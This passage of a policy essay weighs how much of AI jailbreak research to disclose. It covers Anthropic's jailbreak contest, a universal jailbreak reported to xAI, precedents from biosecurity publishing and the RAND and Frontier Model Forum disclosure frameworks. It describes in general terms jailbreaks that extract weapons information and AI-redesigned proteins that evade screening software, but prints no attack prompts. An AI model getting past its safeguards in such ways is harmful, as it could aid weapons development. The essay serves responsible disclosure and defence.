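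Anthropic's account of the contest reports $55,000 in prizes, the number of people who passed each level and the general kinds of strategy that worked, but it does not address Pliny's demand for data. According to Pliny, the company never released any.

Withholding the transcripts made Anthropic's conclusions harder to check. Anthropic itself decided that one of the four successful participants had a universal jailbreak, another was borderline and the other two did not qualify. Pliny complained that the automated grader made many mistakes in both directions. Anthropic reported that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions. But that figure seems to concern submissions the grader refused to mark, so it is little help in estimating how often the grader marked answers wrongly. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't settle this disagreement about a company's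 claims about its own product.

The full record contained more than 300,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical weapons, and some of them succeeded, so publishing all of it would have been reckless. But Anthropic could have partly met Pliny's demand by letting outside experts recheck a sample of the grading, or by releasing the attack prompts without the answers once it had repaired the filters.

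He might have accepted something like this. In the interview he says that data can come out after a delay, and that he does not mind if people keep it from a direct enemy. His associates in BT6 are flexible too. John V says in the interview that they are open "up until we can't be", and that they will accept a contract that forbids disclosure if it gets them access to the newest technology, although Latent Space's page for the episode presents BT6 as a group with no interest in work whose data it cannot open.

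### Making developers act

In computer security, the argument for publishing the full details of flaws long predates chatbots. The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier argued in a 2007 essay that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. A company that can keep a flaw quiet has less reason to pay for the repair, and its customers keep using a product they would otherwise avoid.

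Some AI developers have given researchers reason to think this way. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of Grok, through the address the company gave for such reports. He included screenshots of extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, since a company's record of a danger could be used as evidence against it.

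Companies that do reply may require researchers to keep their findings secret. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She helped to establish coordinated disclosure, which includes a period of secrecy, so she is objecting to secrecy without a time limit.

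Publishing a working biological jailbreak would still be a bad way to apply pressure. When a researcher publishes a flaw in an office program, the people at risk are mostly its users, who can install a fix, change a setting or stop using the program. The people at risk from a biological jailbreak may never have heard of the model, and seeing the prompt gives them no way to protect themselves from someone who uses it.

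Developers can also come under pressure without anyone publishing a jailbreak prompt. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over a jailbreak that concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company. It has no equivalent for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. If they are right, a developer changed its rules because a government intervened, and nobody had to post a working attack. This is only one case, and most researchers can't get a government to suspend a product.

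An ordinary researcher has less leverage. She can publish the name of the model, the date of her report and the developer's response or lack of one. These details will embarrass the developer only if people believe her, and the developer can answer that the jailbreak was trivial. A statement from independent experts who have read the transcript would make that much harder to claim.

### Telling governments and users

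A hospital choosing a chatbot and a legislator deciding whether to regulate it both need to know which model's safeguards failed, on what subject, how badly, and whether the developer has repaired them, but they don't need the attack prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would likewise let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed delay, while keeping the full prompts and the harmful answers private.

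Reporting that a model failed can help attackers even if the method is withheld. If a warning names a model that has not been fixed yet, attackers learn where to try, so the researcher may have to delay the warning itself. Severity is also hard to convey in a summary, because "Model A failed on biology" could mean that the model repeated a school textbook or that it gave serious help with a weapon.

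The suspension of Fable 5 shows what can happen when the public has no way to judge severity. A news report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog cited an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said access might come back after an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling safe. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of how the government decided, but people outside the dispute had little basis for judging whether the suspension was a sensible response to a serious flaw or an overreaction to a small one. When officials read a transcript in secret, the public has to trust their judgment. A severity rating from experts who work for neither the company nor the government would give the public better evidence.

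### Who needs the full transcript

| Purpose | What would be enough | Who has to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Show that AI helps more than an internet search | The design and combined results of a trial | Everyone |
| Show that one model gave dangerous help | The full transcript | Several independent experts |
| Test a filter | Harmful questions and some attack prompts | Defenders, including academics |
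| Train a filter | Many attack prompts, perhaps with answers | Defenders, including academics |
| Make a developer act | The model's name, the date of the report, the response and an expert's confirmation | Everyone |
| Inform governments and users | Scores, a severity rating and the state of the repair | Everyone; some officials may need the transcript |
| Give contributors the results of their work | The contest data | Contributors, and the public after a delay |

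Checking a disputed answer requires the full transcript, and training a filter may require most of one, but neither requires the transcript to be public. Pliny's claim on behalf of contributors is the only argument here for publication for its own sake, and he accepts a delay.

The people who need full text need different parts of it. For record B-014, the researcher could show the 900-word answer to a few experts now, give AP-07 to defenders, and consider publishing AP-07 after the repair. If no academic defender can get AP-07 privately, that strengthens the case for publishing it later, but not the case for publishing the answer, which will be just as dangerous after the repair.

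## How have biologists handled dangerous findings in print?

Biologists argued about withholding results long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. In most of these disputes, the dangerous finding was a fact about a germ or a toxin, like the answer in record B-014, so there was nothing to fix. The most recent dispute also involved faulty software that its makers could fix, which makes it the closest precedent for a jailbreak dataset.

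### Mousepox and the editors' statement of 2003

In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published the unwelcome finding that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that someone could use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

Lewis and colleagues describe the debate over the decision to publish. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics thought such information could only endanger people. A second group at the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

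The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 made the question more urgent. In January 2003 journal editors and scientists met security specialists in Washington, and the next month *Science*, *Nature* and several other journals printed a joint statement. The editors defended the rule that a paper should contain enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also promised to review papers that raised security concerns. They accepted that the harm of publishing might occasionally outweigh the benefit, and said that in such cases the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it.

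The fear that terrorists read journals had some basis. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, though the planned attack never happened.

The 2003 statement left the decision to editors but gave them no test for when harm outweighs benefit. It also acknowledged that scientists spread results through talks and websites, which editors don't control.

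### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. H5N1 rarely passed between people, but 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections died, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures cited by Lewis and colleagues. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

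The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed publication while the debate continued.

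Redaction was difficult because both sides cared about the same details. Opponents of publication worried that the genetic sequences would make it much easier to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for. No system existed for the obvious compromise, sending the full papers privately to health officials and flu researchers, and nobody could set one up quickly. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

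At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Members had heard more about the benefits for surveillance, and the revised papers explained the results more clearly, including that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to the animals than early reports had suggested. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final version to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

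The reversal shows that redaction is hard to sustain when the people who need the missing details have no way to get them. It does not show that the first recommendation was wrong, since six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments largely unresolved.

The dispute also began too late. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference before the board saw the paper, and months of news coverage followed. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to release something shows attackers which approaches experts fear, and may reward scientists who want notoriety. They would rather settle the question before the work starts. US officials later began vetting some proposed flu research before funding it.

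### The missing gene sequence of 2013

In 2013, the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin reported that it differed from the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. Authors normally place gene sequences in a public database, but the discoverers asked, without being prompted, to publish without doing so. The journal agreed because no treatment existed.

Withholding the toxin's sequence, though apparently responsible, meant that fewer research groups could work on a treatment or check whether the toxin was as novel as its discoverers thought. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so withholding the sequence had probably prolonged a false alarm.

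Lewis and colleagues think the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure, because the worst case was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe. They set a higher bar for disclosing the mousepox results, since a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. They also quote a commentary's view that it is unethical to impede rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Authors who keep the only copy of their evidence gain an advantage over competitors and protection from critics, even if they acted only out of caution. This is a good reason for someone else to review the decision to withhold it.

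### The 2025 paper on AI-designed proteins

Laboratories usually order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which use software to check whether an order resembles the DNA of a known toxin or pathogen. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins in ways that the screening software failed to recognise.

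In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz and his co-authors say they then asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would catch thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin. The screening did not catch them. James Diggans of Twist recalls feeling gratitude and excitement when the data arrived, whereas Barton-Cooper got an automated reply from xAI. Afterward, Horvitz's team shared its early paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government.

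Horvitz's *When AI Meets Biology* (Microsoft Research, 2025) says the partners spent ten months confidentially testing the screening software and developing patches. They borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security and disclosed the flaw only after companies had widely adopted the patches. A preprint came out in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper in October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

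The team took much longer to publish than computer-security researchers usually do, and released much less. *Biosecurity culture computer security culture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several habits that are good practice in software but would be bad in biology. They include publishing full details after about 90 days, so that others learn to find similar flaws, and releasing tools that search for weaknesses automatically.

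The companies also helped write the paper. Microsoft's home page for the *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from both DNA companies and from Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN, three firms that work on screening. Their involvement surely made repairs easier, but it also meant that people with a commercial interest in the software helped decide what the public would learn about its faults.

### Where the authors drew the line

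Before publication, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold back more. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. He wanted a shared vocabulary and categories so that reviewers could defend a classification to one another. His company had started from a standard framework for software flaws, which helped but did not fully capture the risks of biological design tools.

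By contrast, another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale (a start-up that makes AI models of proteins), said his company's outside reviewers agreed without much trouble. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. That instruction is useful, but it could also produce agreement by leaving out the hardest question about a biological text, which is how dangerous it will be in ten years.

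Horvitz's team chose gated access, which means checking people's identity and purpose before giving them sensitive material. They sorted their data and code into several tiers by potential hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data higher, and the most critical software at the top. The order makes sense because a data file contains only existing designs, while the software could produce more. The answer in record B-014 differs from attack prompt AP-07 in much the same way.

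The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs the system. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If it approves, she signs a usage agreement that forbids sharing the data, and then receives it.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely. But Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups can't afford such systems and that governments should help pay for them.

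*Science* accepted the arrangement. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The H5N1 researchers had no such arrangement in 2012, and the lack of a private channel made redaction very hard to defend.

Gated access also has drawbacks. IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the paper's authors, so a scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong must request the data from an organisation with a stake in the paper. The expert committee may be entirely fair, but that would be easier to believe if scientists could appeal to someone outside. The non-disclosure terms could also limit how much evidence a critic can publish. Vinson, a participant in the National Academies workshop, raised the question of fairness to scientists with fewer resources and suggested consulting them when designing access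 rules. Horvitz wrote his article within days of publication, so it explains how the system should work but does not record whom the committee has accepted or refused.

### How the repair held up

In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues followed up with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which tested four patched screening tools on a harder version of the original problem. Two performed robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The team concludes that the patches work against widely used design tools, but expects this kind of screening to become less effective as the AI improves.

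They also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, suggesting that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades detection by the patched software. The original flaw may therefore have been less useful to an attacker than the team feared. That does not make the secrecy a mistake, since nobody knew this in 2023 and the delay gave companies time to install the patches.

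IBBIS again controls access to the 2026 paper's supplementary data, and the paper identifies the four suppliers only by number. This prevents attackers from looking up the weakest tool, but also prevents DNA companies from finding the strongest one to buy. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the tools' uneven performance is a risk for companies choosing one. FAR.AI instead named the AI models it tested, which gave buyers and attackers the same information.

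### What US policy covers

Governments call work like the bird flu experiments "dual-use research of concern". The term covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse with little or no modification. The misuse would have to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

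US policy has been narrower than the definition. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018, the rules covered only research that used an organism or toxin on a short list and belonged to one of seven types of experiment. In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that covered more pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Researchers relying on either version would need to check for later changes.

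These rules usually don't cover a chatbot transcript, because the person who produced it was testing software and did no experiment with a listed pathogen. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to watch for risks in some computer-based biology, but it required oversight only for laboratory research. The executive order is aimed at work on infectious agents and toxins, so a replacement policy may well leave transcripts out too.

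Funding is another reason. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that US oversight mainly covers research with federal funding. AI companies test their own models, charities pay for much of the outside testing, and hobbyists often pay for their own. Unlike a university biologist, who may have a review committee, a jailbreaker on a chat server has nobody who is obliged to read her transcript.

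A transcript could arguably still meet the broad definition if it contains a correct answer that would seriously help an attacker. But the definition only helps if it leads to a review. The advisory board that handled the H5N1 papers would be a natural reviewer for difficult cases, but *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* cites critics who say that the government has rarely consulted the board and that the board stopped giving this kind of technical help after 2012. The board has said that earlier policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work. RAND wrote its own disclosure framework partly because it needed to judge hazards that the official rules were not designed for, including those from AI.

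### Applying the precedents to jailbreak data

When a paper describes a dangerous pathogen, no vendor can issue a fix. Waiting 90 days or a year would not have changed Fouchier's virus, though health officials might have used the time to prepare. A delay helped in the screening case because companies could change their software. Record B-014 contains both kinds of material, because AP-07 resembles the screening flaw and the 900-word answer resembles the flu sequences.

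There is less reason to publish a chatbot's answer to a harmful question than there was to publish the details in the flu papers, which could help surveillance teams recognise a dangerous strain. The chatbot's answer usually contains no new science, and its main legitimate use is to prove what the model did, which a few experts can check in private.

The botulinum case shows the risk of letting one group keep that proof to itself. If the answer in record B-014 is nonsense but nobody else has read it, the public may worry about Model A for years. The researcher should therefore arrange for outside experts to see the answer when she decides to withhold it, before anyone challenges her.

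Some of what worked in 2025 would be hard to repeat. Horvitz had Microsoft's reputation and money, and he could reach much of the DNA industry through a consortium of more than 40 companies that already cooperated on screening. His partners could patch software that was already in use, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, describes two newer proposals for controlling access to biological data and AI tools, so gated release may become easier to arrange.

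Journals also matter less for jailbreaks than for biology. The editors' 2003 statement relied on scientists wanting to publish in journals, and *Science* could insist on acceptable terms for the same reason. A person who posts a jailbreak on X doesn't need an editor's approval. Even a researcher who submits a paper may have put a preprint or dataset online first, just as Fouchier gave his talk before the board read his manuscript, and thousands of people may have copies by the time an editor asks about the risk.

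## How does a research group decide what to release?

Journal editors often see a jailbreak dataset too late, so the group that made it usually decides whether to release it. Two organisations have published methods for making that decision. RAND wrote one in October 2025 for its own biosecurity research. It scores how dangerous a project's results could be and attaches an action to the score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, wrote the other in March 2025 for reports on biological safety tests of AI models. It sorts the contents of a report by who may read them.

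### RAND's two forms

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by RAND's Meselson Center, sets out two questionnaires, a scoring system and a review board. It covers only hazardous information, so a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms would also need other rules.

The lead researcher fills in the first questionnaire, Part I, while writing the project proposal. It has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. The first asks whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip most of the remaining questions if the managers agree. One who answers "yes" or "maybe" has to describe the information, who might use it, what harm it could do and how severe that harm would be, and then propose precautions and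 a plan for releasing the results. Part I also asks about the information's potential benefits, including those that are unrelated to the threat but would be lost if the project were dropped. The managers read the answers with the proposal and can approve the project, insist on precautions or stop it.

Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting work, and no later than halfway through the project, because by then it should know more about what it is producing. The early questions cover the hazard in more detail, and the next four cover the likelihood of various risks. The last six cover the consequences, including how well existing measures could prevent misuse, detect it early, trace it to someone and limit the damage. RAND expects some researchers to lack the expertise to answer these questions and lets them answer "I don't know",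 in which case the managers have to examine the issue more closely.

At the end of the project, before publication, the team fills in both forms again and compares the answers with the earlier ones. For people who test AI models, this last round probably matters most, because a team attacking a chatbot can't know in advance whether it will find a universal jailbreak or nothing at all.

### From scores to an action

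The answers about likelihood use a scale from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). RAND adapted it from *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for intelligence analysts. Those rules attach percentages to phrases such as "very unlikely", which people otherwise interpret in different ways. RAND merged the lowest two and the highest two of ODNI's seven ranges, which gives 1–20%, 20–45%, 45–55%, 55–80% and 80–99%. A second scale, for impact, runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

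The team then follows five steps:

1. Score each of the four likelihood questions and the last four consequence questions.
2. Average the likelihood scores, and separately average the consequence scores.
3. Convert each average into an "anchored" score that fits the scale.
4. Find the square where the two scores meet on a grid of five rows and five columns, which gives the risk group.
5. Look up the action for that group.

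| Risk group | Disclosure risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Some | Go ahead, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Major | Go ahead, but show the results only to selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not do the research |

The paper sorts projects into four risk groups, each with its own action, but uses only three labels because it labels both "high" and "critical" risk as "major". As its fourth chapter explains, this is why the paper mentions three categories of risk in one place and four in another. A research team should use the four groups, since projects in one "major" group continue in private and those in the other never take place.

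In RAND's worked example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls into the intermediate group. Its authors could publish their results but would leave out the methodology and sensitive data.

Managers consider the written answers and the project's benefits as well as its risk group. If a hazard is new, severe or hard to judge, they can convene an independent review entity, which RAND also calls a Biosecurity Review Board, with experts from inside and outside the organisation. The board can recommend full publication, publication with parts removed, limited circulation, or not going ahead with the project. Its independence is limited, because the managers choose when to convene it and make the final decision.

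### What the grid can hide

RAND warns that its framework's grid can group very different risks together, drawing on Louis Anthony Cox's 2008 critique of risk matrices. The lowest likelihood score covers both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, although the second implies 100 times the expected harm. As a result, a remote threat of little concern and an unlikely catastrophe that deserves attention can both fall into the intermediate group.

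This is a serious problem for biology, where nearly all the worst outcomes are unlikely. The textbook fact and the expert's correction from the earlier example would both score 1 for likelihood and get the same score for impact, putting them in the same square on the grid. A scorer could easily miss that the correction added a hundred times as much risk by improving an attacker's chance of success far more.

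Averaging can also hide a high score. A hazard that scores 5 on one consequence question and 1 on the other three averages 2, the same as a hazard that scores 2 on all four. The 5 may be the only answer that matters if it means that nobody would notice the misuse in time.

RAND recommends more careful judgement for unlikely but severe events, and perhaps a direct calculation of the expected harm. That is good advice. The numbers in such a calculation will be guesses, but a colleague could see each guess and say which one she disagreed with, which is much harder to do with a score of 2 on a five-point scale.

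### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) assigns each part of a report to one of three groups of readers. Its precautionary rule is that information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information hazard or attract dangerous attention.

| Tier | Readers | Contents |
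|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; outline of the methods; who took part; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-betweens | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed results*; techniques for improving the model's performance* |
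| Private | Those who have to guard against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities*; training data; private datasets |

A threat model here is an account of who might cause harm and how. The asterisks mark items whose tier depends on what the test found. A team that finds nothing alarming can publish the models' names and its main findings. If the test reveals an exploitable weakness, the Forum wants the team to withhold the findings from the public until the developer fixes it. Example tasks belong in the public tier only if they are harmless. A report on a private benchmark should still include one sample question, with a detail such as the virus's name removed.

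Instructions for exploiting a particular model belong in the private tier. They can go to more people once the developer has patched the flaw or a preset period has passed, for which the Forum gives 12 months as an example. The time limit stops a developer from keeping a flaw secret forever by never fixing it, but the flaw may still be open when the period ends. The brief says only that the information "may be shared more widely", which could mean with a trusted network rather than the public. For a biological jailbreak that still works, a trusted network would be the sensible choice.

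The brief gives conflicting advice about naming the model. It says a report should identify a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help with the problem. Later, it says not to publish the name of a model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Model A in record B-014 fits both descriptions, so the researcher could cite the brief for either choice. Withholding the name until the flaw is fixed is more consistent with the rest of the brief.

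The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than a general level of risk. Outsiders could therefore check a claim of safety more easily than a claim of danger. This difference makes sense for a company that wants to release a model, since false reassurance could put people in danger. But a false alarm can also do harm, as the botulinum case showed.

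### The dispute over elicitation

Two footnotes record that the experts the Forum consulted disagreed about elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting the best performance out of a model, such as giving it extra software or training it further. Many of the experts wanted researchers to publish these techniques, but others did not, so the Forum put the techniques in the middle tier.

If a team reports that a model gave little help with biology, readers need to know how hard the team tried to get more out of it. But a good description of how to do that would also help someone misuse the model. The Forum suggests publishing the amount of effort, such as the number of hours, or a general principle, such as the use of tools, and sharing the rest only with trusted readers.

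The compromise works well for jailbreaks. AISI has told readers a good deal about various models by publishing how long its experts took to break them, but not how they did it. The score in record B-014, 58 of 72 questions, would mean more if the researcher added how long she spent looking for AP-07. The compromise is harder to apply to an academic paper whose main contribution is a new technique, because the authors would have to withhold the technique they want credit for.

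### Record B-014 under both schemes

Suppose the researcher's team had planned its test of Model A under RAND's rules. She answers "yes" to the first question of Part I because the test is meant to show whether the model gives hazardous answers. As precautions, she proposes to keep the answers on a restricted computer and to recruit two biologists who can read them. Eight weeks later, after finding AP-07, she fills in Part II.

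She scores the likelihood as 3 because she thinks there is about an even chance that somebody would misuse the record if she published all of it. She scores the consequences as 2 because most people who copied AP-07 could do little with the model's output. These scores match RAND's worked example and put the record in the intermediate group. A colleague would score the consequences as 5 because one of those people might have a laboratory. His score would move the record across the grid, perhaps into a group whose results the public never sees. Whether to score the usual case, as she does, or the worst case, as he does, matters more than anything else on the form.

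The table follows her scores. Neither scheme has rules specifically for jailbreak transcripts, so the entries are interpretations.

| Part of the record | RAND, intermediate group | Forum, before the repair | Forum, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's name | Publish, unless the team considers it hazardous | Probably withhold | Publish |
| Harmful questions | Withhold | Private, except for a harmless example | Private, except for a harmless example |
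| AP-07 | Withhold | Private | Wider sharing possible |
| 900-word answer | Withhold | Private or trusted networks | Private or trusted networks |
| Rubric | Withhold | Private | Private |
| Scores | Publish | Withhold | Publish |

Neither scheme would release the questions, the attack prompt, the answer or the rubric to the public on the first day. The schemes differ mainly on the scores and the model's name. RAND's intermediate group allows the researcher to publish results immediately if they contain nothing hazardous, but the Forum would withhold even the findings until Model A is safe.

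The schemes also differ in what happens after a repair. The Forum has a rule for this. RAND makes its last assessment at the end of the project, and if the developer fixes Model A six months later, none of RAND's forms include a reminder to reconsider AP-07. RAND's team could easily add a date for another review.

RAND's method also has the advantage of starting early enough to stop a dangerous project, whereas the Forum's applies only once there is something to report. It covers benefits too, and specifies who makes the decision, while the Forum's brief doesn't specify who decides that confidence is "high". The two would work well together, with a group using RAND's forms to decide whether the project goes ahead and who is responsible, and the Forum's tiers to decide what happens to each part of the record.

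The Forum lists government agencies as possible readers in both restricted tiers, but one of the experts RAND consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if researchers share it on a need-to-know basis.

### Ten groups with the same finding

Both methods assume that a group controls what happens to its finding. But other people may have found AP-07 too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why this makes publication more likely than it should be.

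Imagine that ten groups have the same jailbreak and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group considers the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65*

Here *p* is each group's chance of making the mistake and *N* is the number of groups. If *p* is 10% and *N* is ten, the jailbreak has about a 65% chance of becoming public. With two groups the chance is 19%, and with twenty it is 88%.

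Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that everyone else who bid in an auction thinks the winner paid too much. Similarly, the group that publishes is the one most optimistic about publication. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless and the ten groups are right on average, because the most optimistic group determines the outcome.

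Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example from publishing. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions. They worked out the mechanism and published it, so one magazine's decision was enough to end the secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake.

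The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Real groups read the same guidance and ask the same experts, so they will often be wrong together. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance of publication would fall to 10%. Nobody knows how many people typically hold the same biological jailbreak either, so the exact figure should not be taken seriously. But the risk does grow with the number of people who could publish, and for jailbreaks those people include hobbyists with no oversight.

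The unilateralist's curse applies only to material that should stay private. If publishing AP-07 after the repair does more good than harm, it is useful to have ten groups who might publish it. The 900-word answer is still dangerous after the repair, so the curse still applies to it.

### What outside review can do

The groups could address this problem by talking to one another, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that they may not know who the other groups are, and that discussing an information hazard may itself disclose it.

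A group can also require a higher expected benefit before it releases anything. In one version of the model, estimates of an action's value are typically off by about one unit. A group on its own should act if it expects any benefit. With two groups, each should act only if it expects a benefit of at least 0.54 units, and with four groups the threshold is 1. Researchers can't measure the value of publishing a transcript this precisely, but they can apply the idea. If a researcher thinks others have probably found the same jailbreak and nobody has published it, their silence is evidence that she may be missing a reason not to publish.

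The most practical remedy is for all the groups to accept somebody else's decision, and it hardly matters whose. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone agreed to let the tallest person decide, though they don't recommend this. If all ten groups followed the decision of one panel with no better judgment than any of them, the chance of wrongful publication would fall from 65% to 10%.

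Ten separate review boards would do much less. If each group's own board cut its chance of a mistake from 10% to 3%, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one of the ten published. RAND's board may protect RAND from its own errors, but it can't stop a jailbreaker elsewhere from publishing the same prompt. The argument for outside review is therefore partly an argument for shared review, which neither RAND's framework nor the Forum's brief provides.

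The panel would need a sensible voting rule. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. Suppose nine reviewers are considering a harmless report, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If every reviewer has a veto, there is a 61% chance that the report is blocked. If a majority decides, the chance is below 0.1%. In practice the reviewers would share some mistakes, so the gap would be smaller. The same effect may explain why the Twist Bioscience and Microsoft report kept losing information until every reviewer was satisfied. For a biological transcript, it would be reasonable to require more than a simple majority to approve release, because a panel can later reverse a refusal but not a release.

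One possible reviewer for these datasets is the national body that Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* to oversee risky biology. According to RAND's summary of a later paper by members of the same group, such an authority would enforce rules, offer routine technical advice, and let people report incidents without punishment. It could serve many research groups. It is unclear whether it would review chatbot transcripts, since existing US rules on risky research rarely cover them.

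Funders could do some of this review earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has published guidance for them. HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders* reports that it covers information hazards as well as laboratory accidents and deliberate misuse. Under the guidance, funders would review only proposals that had passed a scientific evaluation, and would write safety conditions into their grant agreements. A funder who supports several testing groups could apply one standard to all of them and withhold money from any group that ignored it. Funders have no such leverage over hobbyists or companies that pay for their own tests.

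After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee of experts from different fields to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told a National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors to make changes but had not rejected any paper on safety or security grounds. This record may reassure scientists who fear that outside review means censorship. A sceptic could take it as a sign that the committee does little, but possibly few authors send a journal anything bad enough to reject.

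### The case for mavericks

The best-known objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that the world might be worse off if people had always deferred to the majority, because a lot of progress came from individuals who did things their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to those papers presumably thought he should not leak them.

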